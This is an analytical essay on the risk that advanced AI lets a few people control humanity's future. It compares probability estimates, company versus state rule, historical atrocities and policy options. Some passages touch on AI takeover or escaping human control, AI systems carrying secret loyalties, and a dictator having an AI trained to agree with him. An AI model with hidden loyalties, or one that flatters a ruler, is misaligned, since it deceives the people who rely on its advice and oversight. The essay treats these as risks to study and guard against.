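*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post of 26 November that links to Forethought's newsletter, gives a recent and unusually detailed estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) arrives this century, and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

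The estimate would just cover a world ruled by a body the size of the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo, which had 24 members when it was chosen in 2022. It includes small groups that would rule kindly, but excludes a dictatorship confined to one country, however brutal, and a company that dominates the AI economy but still obeys the law. The estimate therefore overlaps with both corporate monopoly and totalitarian government but is not an estimate of either.

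Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The largest contributors are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader allying with a top AI company. nonplus writes that "Routes involving an AI company leader only add up to about 8%". That 8% could cover just the routes where a company leader acts without a head of government, or every route that involves a company leader, including the alliance.

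The narrower meaning fits the explanation that follows better. nonplus attributes the low figure mainly to the company's own government, which can notice the threat and act against it. A company allied with the head of government has much less of this problem. If the narrower meaning is right, more than 8 of the 23 points involve company leaders, because the alliance is additional to those 8. If the broader one is right, at least 15 points involve no company leader. Either way, the alliance is an overlapping case and should be counted only once.

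nonplus combined gut estimates with a small model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges around the results.

### What the conditions do to the number

The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold. To get the chance that everything happens, we have to multiply:

chance of superintelligence this century × chance of solving alignment if it arrives × 23%

If the first chance is 80% and the second is 50%, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 23% = 9.2%. The table shows the result for other values, which are illustrations and not anyone's forecasts.

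| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Fewer than 25 people in control | Company-leader routes (from the 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 50% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| 95% | 80% | 17.5% | 6.1% |

Someone who is confident in both assumptions estimates a risk five times as high as someone who doubts them, even though both accept the 23% figure.

These products are a little too low as overall estimates, because a small group might take over even if one of the assumptions fails, for example by using AI well short of superintelligence. In the middle row, there is a 60% chance that at least one assumption fails. If the chance of a takeover in those cases were 5%, it would add 3 points and bring the total to about 12%.

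### Chief executives and world governments

Members of the AI Futures Project considered a narrower event, a single chief executive using AI to effectively become dictator of the world. Their guesses range from 2% to 20% if AI itself doesn't take over. This range reflects disagreement among the members, not a margin of error around a shared estimate. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were 70%, the overall probability would range from 1.4% to 14%.

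The 8% for company leaders falls within that range, but the two estimates agree less closely than this suggests. nonplus counts groups of up to 24 people, whereas the AI Futures Project counted only a lone dictator and thought the probability would be higher if it included groups. The estimates also assume different conditions. People could avoid an AI takeover because nobody builds superintelligence, which would make it much harder for a chief executive to rule the world.

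Caplan's estimate in "The Totalitarian Threat" dates from 2008 and is explicitly about totalitarian government. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. This is an overall probability, so it needs no multiplying. He presented it as guesswork, but he also said how it would change if he learned certain facts about the future:

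| If Caplan learned that... | His probability would be |
|---|---|
| the number of independent countries would not fall | 0.1% |
| genetic screening for personality would become cheap and accurate, and parents would be free to choose | 3% |
| the same screening would exist under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| only one country would remain | 25% |

The number of countries makes a 250-fold difference, far more than the technology does. The figures also imply that Caplan put the chance of a single world state at no more than 20%, since a higher chance would make the last row alone contribute more than 5% (0.2 × 25%) to his total. He wrote long before today's AI, and someone who thinks AI makes world government much easier to achieve could accept his whole table and still reach a higher total.

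Another LessWrong post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, is far more pessimistic. It puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default at more than 50%. In the writer's simulation, the time to prevent this runs out around 2027, but the writer expects the post to be wrong in specific ways and asks readers to challenge the model's assumptions. Stable autocracy is a broad category, and many such regimes would have more than 25 people in charge.

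### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey on the subject, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. Experts rated the severity of the risks in which they had expertise. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

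The average estimate was an 18.0% chance that power centralisation would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate was 11%.

The 18% estimate covers much more than dictatorship. The survey defined power centralisation as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups and so increasing inequality, without separating companies from states. It classed harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of global democratic collapse. For comparison, Amazon's sales in 2025 were about $700 billion. An expert who expected a few AI companies to overcharge their customers by more than $100 billion over five years could have classed that as catastrophic even if no democracy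 collapsed.

The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated, which would lower it. They also describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

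The comparisons between risks are more informative. The experts ranked power centralisation fourth for severity, at 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks that each scored 3.49. It was among the top three concerns of 23.5% of them, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. They expected countermeasures to reduce the risk from power centralisation from 18% to 11%, a smaller reduction than for some other dangers, such as racing between AI developers, which fell from 16.6% to 7%. One participant attributed this to the organisations developing AI often being the ones best placed to capture its benefits.

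For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned AI developers, governments and other regulators most of the responsibility for finding a solution. These organisations are also the most likely to gain from power centralisation.

### Amodei's ranking

Dario Amodei of Anthropic ranks four kinds of actor that might use AI to seize or entrench power by how much they worry him, but gives no probabilities (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). The Chinese Communist Party comes first because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government with a high-tech surveillance system. Democracies with advanced AI come second because AI could reduce the number of people needed to run an army or intelligence service. Third are other undemocratic countries that host large data centres. Their rulers could seize the machines but couldn't develop better models themselves.

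AI companies come last. Amodei acknowledges that they have data centres, models, expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, whom they could try to manipulate. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to set up an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. nonplus gives a similar reason for the 8%.

Amodei admits that the subject is awkward for the head of an AI company, and he has a lot of money at stake. At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, according to a chart in *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). A ranking that puts companies last suggests that governments should worry less about Anthropic. Putting China first supports the chip export controls that Amodei has long advocated, which also hold back competitors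 such as Moonshot.

His second choice is harder to explain by self-interest, because the American government was one of Anthropic's customers. The next month he refused the Pentagon's demands over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which hurt the company considerably. His reasons should be judged on their merits, but the order of the list shouldn't count as independent evidence that companies are less dangerous. He also says nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

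One objection to putting China first is that an authoritarian state need not be aggressive abroad, and may want to silence critics at home without wanting to rule other countries. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman for almost fifty years and stayed on good terms with both Iran and the United States. China fought its last full-scale war in 1979, while the United States, a democracy, invaded Iraq in 2003.

The objection matters for any estimate of worldwide control, because an autocracy would have to take the lead in AI and then use it to subdue everyone else. Suppose the chance of an autocracy taking the lead is 30%. If its chance of then subduing everyone else is one in three, the chance of worldwide control is 10%, but if it is one in ten, the total is 3%. China's past behaviour is some evidence for a lower figure, though the United States was stronger at the time. China's claims to Taiwan and most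 of the South China Sea suggest a higher one, and a government with a decisive lead might also disarm its rivals out of fear of what they would do if they caught up.

The objection is much weaker against the part of Amodei's argument about China itself. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there, and says the Chinese people are the most likely victims. That outcome wouldn't require foreign conquest, and it wouldn't count towards the 23%, although it would affect 1.4 billion people.

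### Why power might stay distributed

All of these forecasters take seriously that AI could upset the present balance of power. The first argument against them is that this balance looks robust. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. 80,000 Hours, though worried about the future, points out that global income inequality is falling.

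In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a more general reason to doubt that a sudden seizure of power is likely. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it ends in superintelligence.

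Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw most of the productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s, because owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors. Even if AI spreads a few times faster than electricity did, a company with a much better model would still need years to turn it into control of the economy. That would give competitors time to catch up and legislators time to act.

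Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Governing a country is about as open-ended as a task can be, and so is a coup, where the plotters get one attempt and can't test the plan beforehand. The three researchers still want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

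Dictators may also find it harder to do without people than they hope. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier in Foreign Affairs. Rulers have long had to choose between capable subordinates, who are the most dangerous, and loyal ones, who are often incompetent. AI offers a way out of that choice, but people still have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. A few engineers could delay an alert or change which threats the system reports without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call them digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes sold the throne.

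Russia has already made concessions to keep its IT specialists. When they began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government let them defer military service, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Officials can also obstruct automation. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

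Most autocracies also can't build frontier AI and have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the United Arab Emirates' flagship data centre, so the ruler of Abu Dhabi will depend on companies that must obey American law. Gunitsky notes that the American government showed how quickly it could withdraw access when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

Ordinary people could also gain. Page argues that AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly evenly, which should help patients deal with doctors, customers with firms and voters with politicians. For example, a voter's AI agent could compare a minister's speech with everything the minister said before the election. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment calls AI a crucial tool of repression but also says autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption.

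### The reply

Kulveit and colleagues think the present distribution of power depends on institutions' need for human participation, so they would not accept it as evidence about the future. If they are right, two centuries of new technology mostly making people better off is weak evidence about a technology that removes that need. Slow change wouldn't prevent the loss of power either, because the change they describe is already gradual. Voters might notice that they were losing influence, but the companies replacing people with AI would be getting richer and could spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion.

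The slow adoption of electricity is also less reassuring about a coup than about the economy. A president planning a coup needs only the army and a few ministries to adopt AI, and can order them to do so. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Governments often miss such targets, but this one doesn't depend on thousands of businesses deciding that AI is worth adopting.

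Digital praetorians might make a dictator less secure without giving anyone else a say. Rome's guards murdered and replaced several emperors, but Rome remained an empire. A regime that depended on 20 engineers would still have a tiny group in charge, and the engineers may not be necessary for long. Gunitsky himself spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. When a dictator rents AI from abroad, the supplier and its government hold the power he lacks. This makes local tyranny harder, but it also makes it easier for power to become concentrated worldwide.

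Wide access to AI also does not guarantee that its benefits are widely shared. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic gain. That company could become too rich to challenge even if everyone had an excellent AI assistant.

The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve. If it keeps improving at about its present pace, the argument that power will stay distributed is convincing for the next several years, because a government or company that overreached would face rivals with models about as good as its own. Cotra accepts that the leading companies are close together now, but worries that an intelligence explosion could separate them. Evidence about such an explosion is only beginning to appear. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has about doubled makes Cotra's concern somewhat more likely to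 be right, but a doubling is far too small to settle the matter.

### How much the numbers are worth

Historical rates give much lower figures than the forecasters do. Since 1990, rich democracies have broken down at a rate of 0.7% a decade. If that rate continued, each such country would have about a 5% chance of losing its democracy by 2100. World control by fewer than 25 people is far more extreme and has never happened. Any estimate near 20% therefore depends almost entirely on the belief that AI will make historical rates a poor guide, and the forecasters have no data from a world in which it has done so.

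Breaking a scenario into steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't supply the missing data. Suppose a route to power has four steps, and we know only that each has a chance between 40% and 80%. The chance of all four could then be anywhere from 2.6% (0.4⁴) to 41% (0.8⁴).

Listing many routes can also push the total up. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole put them at 58% on average, but when others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. Someone who estimates the probabilities of a dozen routes to dictatorship and adds them could likewise overestimate the total, while someone who thinks of only two or three routes could underestimate it.

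There are also few forecasters, and they influence one another. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names only three organisations doing much of this research, Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, and its writer belongs to one of them. People mostly join such groups because they already think the danger is serious, which probably raises their estimates. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

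We also can't check most of the forecasts in time to learn from them. Caplan's covers two thousand years, and nonplus's condition alone runs to the end of the century. The Delphi forecasts end in 2030, but even then people could argue about whether a particular $100 billion loss came from power centralisation.

I would therefore put little weight on whether the right figure is 5% or 25%.

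## How bad would each outcome be?

Harm to the people ruled and harm to the long-run future are separate questions, and 80,000 Hours treats them separately. A dictator could treat everyone well and still make the future much worse than it might have been by permanently imposing his own ideas. If a cruel regime killed millions of people but collapsed ten years later, its subjects' grandchildren could still live normal lives.

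The two outcomes are awkward to compare because totalitarian rule is harmful by definition, whereas a corporate monopoly under a working government might do little worse than overcharge people. It is fairer to compare totalitarian government with rule by a company.

### Four cases

In July 1937, Stalin's Politburo approved a secret order that gave each Soviet region a quota of people to shoot. The quotas came to about 76,000 at first, but regional police chiefs asked for more, and by late 1938 the police had shot about 387,000 people under this order alone. Police records list 681,692 executions for political offences in 1937 and 1938. The economist Michael Ellman, who allowed for deaths in custody and gaps in the records, put the death toll at 950,000 to 1.2 million. According to the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might side with the enemy.

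Mao's government killed far more people, mostly without intending to. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from the villages based on those reports. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) give a range of 16.5 to 45 million rural deaths. They found that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, the opposite of what we would expect from an ordinary crop failure. The state had demanded a larger share from places where it expected good harvests, and didn't adjust its demands when the harvests fell short. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him, and the worst year of the famine followed.

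The East India Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. When the rains failed four years later, it forgave less than 5% of the land tax, then raised the tax by 10% for the following year. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, which would be about 10 million people. He said revenue had held up because it was "violently kept up to its former standard". The historian Rajat Datta estimates far fewer deaths, about 1.2 million.

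King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. His soldiers and the companies that leased land from him forced villagers to collect wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men delivered it, and killed or mutilated people whose villages delivered too little. Adam Hochschild estimates that the population fell by half, or about 10 million. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson puts the fall between 1885 and 1920 at roughly one to five million. Nobody took a proper census until the 1920s, and the fall includes a drop in births as well as deaths from violence, hunger and disease.

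The Congo Free State is hard to classify as either company rule or totalitarian rule. Other governments recognised it as a state, and it had an army and courts, but Leopold ran it for profit and took shares in the companies that worked there. He answered to neither shareholders nor the Belgian parliament. He had little interest in what the Congolese believed, as long as they brought in rubber.

| Case | Deaths, in millions | Rough share of the population |
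|---|---|---|
| Stalin's terror, 1937–38 | 0.7–1.2 | 0.4–0.7% |
| Great Leap famine, 1959–61 | 16.5–45 | 2.5–7% |
| Bengal famine, 1769–70 | 1.2–10 | 4–33% |
| Congo, about 1885–1920 | 1–10 (fall in population) | 9–50% |

### Comparing the death tolls

Mao's famine killed the most people of the four, while Stalin's terror probably killed fewer than either the Bengal famine or Leopold's rule in the Congo. As a share of the population, the company's rule in Bengal and Leopold's in the Congo look at least as deadly as Stalin's terror and Mao's famine, but the shares for Bengal and the Congo rest on guesses about how many people lived there beforehand.

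The periods also differ. Stalin's terror lasted two years, while the figures for the Congo cover more than thirty and include deaths from epidemics that colonial rule spread but didn't start. A severe drought in eighteenth-century Bengal would probably have killed many people under any ruler, because nobody could bring in grain by rail. China in 1959 had railways and enough food to prevent most of the famine deaths.

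These cases are also extreme. Hundreds of governments have held power since 1900, and most did nothing comparable to what Stalin and Mao did. Few companies have governed a territory, and nearly all that did were colonisers ruling foreigners whom they regarded as inferior, so their record may reflect conquest more than commerce. Averaging over all companies would be even more misleading, because most have never had an army.

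India allows a slightly better comparison because the place stayed the same when the British Crown replaced the East India Company as its ruler in 1858. In the famine of 1876 to 1878, more than five million people died in British territory while merchants kept exporting grain. A famine in Bengal in 1943 killed between two and three million. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine of this kind has happened in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. India has had none since independence. This suggests that whether Indians could remove their rulers mattered more than whether those rulers were a company or a state.

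### Why state rule might be worse

C. S. Lewis wrote in 1949 that he would rather live under robber barons than under "omnipotent moral busybodies". He reasoned that a robber baron's greed may at some point be satisfied, but people who torment us for our own good have a clear conscience and don't stop. Ideology can give rulers a reason to harm people who threaten nobody. The Khmer Rouge wanted to turn Cambodia into a society of peasants, and according to 80,000 Hours they murdered a quarter of the population between 1975 and 1979. A company that only wanted money would have had no reason to do this.

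Totalitarian states also try to control parts of life that a business would normally ignore. Soviet schools taught children to admire Pavlik Morozov, a boy who had supposedly denounced his own father to the authorities. Even people who were never arrested had to be careful about what they said to their families, a harm that death tolls don't include.

States can use force to stop people leaving. In January 1933, during a Soviet famine, Stalin ordered the police to stop peasants leaving Ukraine and the north Caucasus in search of food. A company's customers can usually take their business elsewhere, at least until a monopoly closes off the alternatives.

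### Why company rule might be worse

Six years after the Bengal famine, Adam Smith wrote that government by a company of merchants was perhaps the worst of all governments. A king has some interest in his country growing rich, because he can then collect more tax. The East India Company's merchants wanted to buy Bengal's goods as cheaply as possible, so they profited from keeping the producers poor. The Company's officials planned to take their fortunes home to Britain, and Smith wrote that they wouldn't care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country the day after they left.

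A company also has no general duty to the public. A citizen can demand a pension or a trial because the law promises them, and judges can draw on centuries of cases, whereas a customer has a contract that the company may be free to end. Official promises of rights can help even under a dictatorship. In December 1965, for example, Soviet dissidents gathered in Moscow to demand that the government respect its own constitution. But such promises do little against a determined tyrant. Stalin's 1936 constitution guaranteed freedom of speech and the press, but his police began shooting people by quota the following summer.

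A company whose machines supplied everything its leaders wanted would also lose its business reason to keep customers alive. Rose Hadshar told the 80,000 Hours podcast that mass starvation is a serious worry in a world where nobody can earn a wage. She said rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them very little.

### Which differences would survive AI?

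The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles down to rule has a reason to protect his victims, because he wants to keep robbing them. Kings and companies likewise have some interest in the welfare of the people they live off. If AI does all the work, neither governments nor companies have that interest, and Smith's comparison between kings and merchants is much weaker.

But a ruler who doesn't need people's work has less reason to force them to do it. Leopold's men terrorised villages because collecting rubber required human labour, and Mao's officials took grain because the cities and the export trade depended on it. With machines to tap the rubber and farm the grain, neither would have had that motive. Rulers might still see people as an obstacle, since people take up land and use electricity that the rulers could want for something else.

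The argument about force would give little reason to think one outcome worse than the other. A company that ruled a country through automated police would have the same means of coercion as a state. Whether people could leave would depend on whether somewhere else remained free, not on whether a company or a government ruled them.

Of the motives for controlling people, ideology would survive advanced AI best, because a ruler can care about what people believe without needing anything from them. AI would also make belief much easier to police. A totalitarian state would therefore be worse to live under than a corporate monopoly, since it would keep interfering in people's lives after it had no economic reason to. A company seems more likely to neglect people than to persecute them. This difference isn't reliable, though, because the heads of AI companies often have strong views about humanity's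 future, and a founder with absolute power might try to act on them.

A legal tradition could also make a difference if it affected how developers trained the AI. Officials building a system for a state would at least have a body of law to give it, but that law would reliably protect people only if the system followed it even when the ruler objected.

### Who rules, and who can correct them

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a human dictator with an AI system that takes over, rather than a company with a state, but its points about people apply to both companies and states. People vary enormously in kindness, and those willing to take power for themselves are more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty. But Davidson notes that such people often do harm to get ahead,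 and that someone already at the top, with every material comfort, has less reason to.

Readers of the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about how bad the worst case would be. One thought it plausible that Hitler, with no practical limits, would have killed more than 95% of humanity, because he spared many people only while he needed their cooperation. Another replied that most people, once they are fed and safe, want others to love, admire or fear them, and a dictator can't have that if everyone is dead. The first reader expected AI companions to satisfy such wishes just as well. The reply gives some reason to expect survivors, but a ruler who wants people to fear him could still treat them horribly.

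Davidson said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* that even ten rulers would be better than one, because ten people bring more moral views, have to argue and compromise, and are a little less likely to all be psychopaths. He also thinks competence is underrated, and the four cases support this, since Mao's blunders killed many times more people than Stalin's deliberate executions. Davidson expects the heads of AI companies to be more competent than heads of state, although he says some are more dogmatic than others. Greater competence would count slightly in favour of company rule, provided the ruler also meant well.

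AI advice wouldn't make every ruler competent, because a dictator could ignore it or have the system trained to agree with him. The trait Davidson values most in a ruler is willingness to let people with very different ideas develop and test those ideas.

Even when outsiders intervened, they were slow. Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, three years after the famine, but left it governing India for another 85 years. Leopold gave up the Congo in 1908 after a campaign led by E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk who had noticed that the ships bringing rubber to Antwerp went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. In both cases, a stronger government or foreign opinion could put pressure on the people responsible. A ruler with no equals would be much harder to pressure, whether he had started out as a president or a chief executive.

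### The case for a benevolent ruler

Some writers think life under concentrated power could be quite good. *Extreme power concentration* gives three reasons, though it treats none of them as very convincing. AI could create so much wealth that powerless people would live better than today's rich. Rulers who knew they could never lose power would have no practical need to jail critics. And someone might take power reluctantly, to stop a dangerous race, and then use it well.

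The argument from wealth, which *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* also makes, is stronger than it may sound. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger than in 2025, it would produce about $11,800 trillion a year. Giving each of 8.2 billion people $20,000 a year would cost $164 trillion, or 1.4% of the total, so a ruler would need only a little goodwill to do it.

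A ruler would need only a little generosity to provide for everyone. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. A ruler who gave away the same share could pay everyone's income four times over. But billionaires choose whom to help, and a dictator could likewise exclude people he disliked.

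The claim that secure rulers become kinder is also untested, because no ruler has ever been completely secure, but history gives some grounds for doubt. Stalin had beaten all his rivals in the party years before the terror and still saw enemies everywhere. Leopold faced no serious danger of losing his throne over the Congo, and he spent part of the profits on grand buildings in Belgium.

*AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that power corrupts people by cutting them off from others' expectations, which are part of the reason most people behave decently. This would apply even to a ruler who feared nobody. He could ask his AI for honest criticism, but he might not keep asking.

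Even if the ruler stayed kind, everyone else would depend on his kindness. A slave with a gentle master may be comfortable, but the master can change his mind or die, and the slave has no say in either. Hadshar thinks a well-fed population living on handouts would have lost something important if it had no part in deciding how to live.

### What a few rulers could do to the long-run future

Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay is part of *Better Futures*, a series that starts from the claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. A comfortable world might still fall far short, for instance if it created vast numbers of conscious AI systems and treated them badly. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5% to 10% of what it could be. On that view, the future would probably fall well short of its potential even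 without a dictator, so we shouldn't use a perfect world as the baseline for measuring the damage a dictator would do.

A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about what is truly valuable, because superintelligent advisers and unlimited time would let him work out what that is, and he would then want to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange to him that he wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, different people will reach different conclusions however long they reflect. He might also refuse to reflect or, as politicians do now, choose advisers who take his present beliefs for granted.

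They are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Suppose most people want a pleasant life in our galaxy and care little about the rest of the universe, while a small minority cares about the whole universe. The minority could give up its claims nearby in return for the distant galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. This requires someone with the right values to have something to trade, which becomes less likely as fewer people hold power.

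Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* turns this into a simple model. A fraction *p* of people would devote distant resources to the best possible use, and a fraction *q* would want the same resources for something incompatible. Everyone else is content with what is nearby. If *N* people of these types share power, the expected share of the possible value is:

expected share = *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*)

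If one person in 10,000 belongs to each of the two small groups, this gives:

| People sharing power | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

The gain from dividing power comes from trade, not from putting better people in charge on average. A single ruler has a one in 10,000 chance of having the right values, and would control everything. Among 10,000 rulers, we would expect one to have the right values, and that person would control a ten-thousandth of everything. The average amount of power held by people with the right values is the same in both cases, but trade lets that one person achieve far more with a small share. This advantage would mostly disappear if most people came to want distant galaxies for themselves.

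Sharing power could also help people pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person cares a thousandth as much about a dollar spent on ending cruelty to animals as about a dollar spent on themselves. Nobody will pay for it alone. But if more than 1,000 such people agree to contribute a dollar each, each of them gets something they value more than the dollar they gave up. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) tentatively takes this as a reason to distribute power fairly widely.

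Having more rulers also brings dangers. One of them might threaten to do something terrible unless the others gave way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value. *The value of moral diversity* also considers people who would wreck everything if they could. If a single person could do so, adding rulers beyond about 10,000 would make things worse. Without that danger, the benefits level off at around a million. These figures depend on guesses about how common each type of person is, and the essay suggests that the best number is probably higher still, partly because concentrated power is unfair and tends to attract bad people.

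MacAskill draws little distinction between companies and states. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he argues that a worldwide autocracy would be much more likely if a single company or country developed superintelligence without extensive checks. He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them, so that later generations could undo early mistakes. Thomas Jefferson once proposed the same for every law after 19 years. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his general arguments surprisingly robust but suspects that many of his proposals wouldn't have the effect he wants.

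A company's board might have ten members, and China's Politburo has 24, so company rule and one-party rule would both come near the top of the table. Both are probably worse than the table suggests, because the model assumes rulers are as varied as people picked at random from the whole world. Executives who have worked together for years, or officials who rose through the same party, may share most of their blind spots. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that a joint takeover by a company and a government could lead to better reflection than a takeover by either alone, because the two groups would disagree about at least some things.

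## Does guarding against one outcome invite the other?

Political thinkers have long worried both about states that crush their people and about states too weak to protect people from private power. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people are free only while state and society are about equally strong, a balance they call the narrow corridor. A state that is too strong suppresses society, while one that is too weak can't keep order or protect anyone's rights, so clans, warlords or rich families end up in charge.

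*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push a country out of the corridor between a despotic state and a weak one. A government that can analyse everything people do might become despotic, while one that adopts the technology more slowly than companies and private groups might lose its authority. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, Hammond expects the loss of authority by default, with slow governments breaking up or retreating to a few core tasks.

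The corridor's drawback as a guide to AI is that its "society" includes both citizens and companies. A country whose ministers took orders from Halden, the imaginary AI monopoly, would seem to have a strong society even if its citizens had no power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) avoids this problem by treating people, enterprises, the state and AI systems as separate centres of power.

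Acemoglu and Robinson think state and society can both grow stronger as each tries to keep up with the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate countries over time. Its ratings put Britain inside the corridor throughout, with state and society both gaining strength, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. This is weak support for the theory, because the model had probably been trained on text about their book.

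If the theory is right, a policy that only moves power from companies to the government will make monopoly less likely and totalitarianism more likely, but a policy that adds checks on both companies and the government could reduce both dangers. Any choice also affects the danger that AI escapes human control, which matters even to someone who mainly fears what people will do with obedient AI. The table gives the most likely effects of six policies.

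| Policy | Rule by a company | Unchecked rule by a government | AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state project | Less likely, unless executives run the project | More likely | Unclear |
| Several regulated companies | Less likely while they stay close together | Less likely, if regulators can't play favourites | More likely if they race |
| Breaking up a dominant company | Less likely | Unclear | More likely if the new companies race |
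| Open-weight release | Less likely | Less likely at first | More likely |
| Licensing | Unclear | More likely | Less likely |
| One international project | Less likely | Less likely, unless one country captures it | Less likely if other projects stop |

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project that trains all of the West's most capable models with several competing projects. Forethought considers the question very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power.

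A single project would have no Western competitor with both the skill to find a secret loyalty in its AI and a reason to expose it. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so outsiders would have to use weaker ones. And it would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies would, because the president's time is limited.

Secrecy would make this worse. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, yet in Congress only a handful of leaders knew it existed (Bostrom, 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). Even Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned about it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. An AI project would need far fewer people, so there would be fewer who might tell a journalist or a senator about it.

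Forethought suggests ways to limit a single project. The law could allow it only to train and test models, and require it to share them with private companies that would adapt and sell them. The law could also bar the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. But a monopoly would share its models only as long as somebody could force it to, whereas competing companies sell theirs to avoid losing customers. Forethought has seen no plan that explains what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

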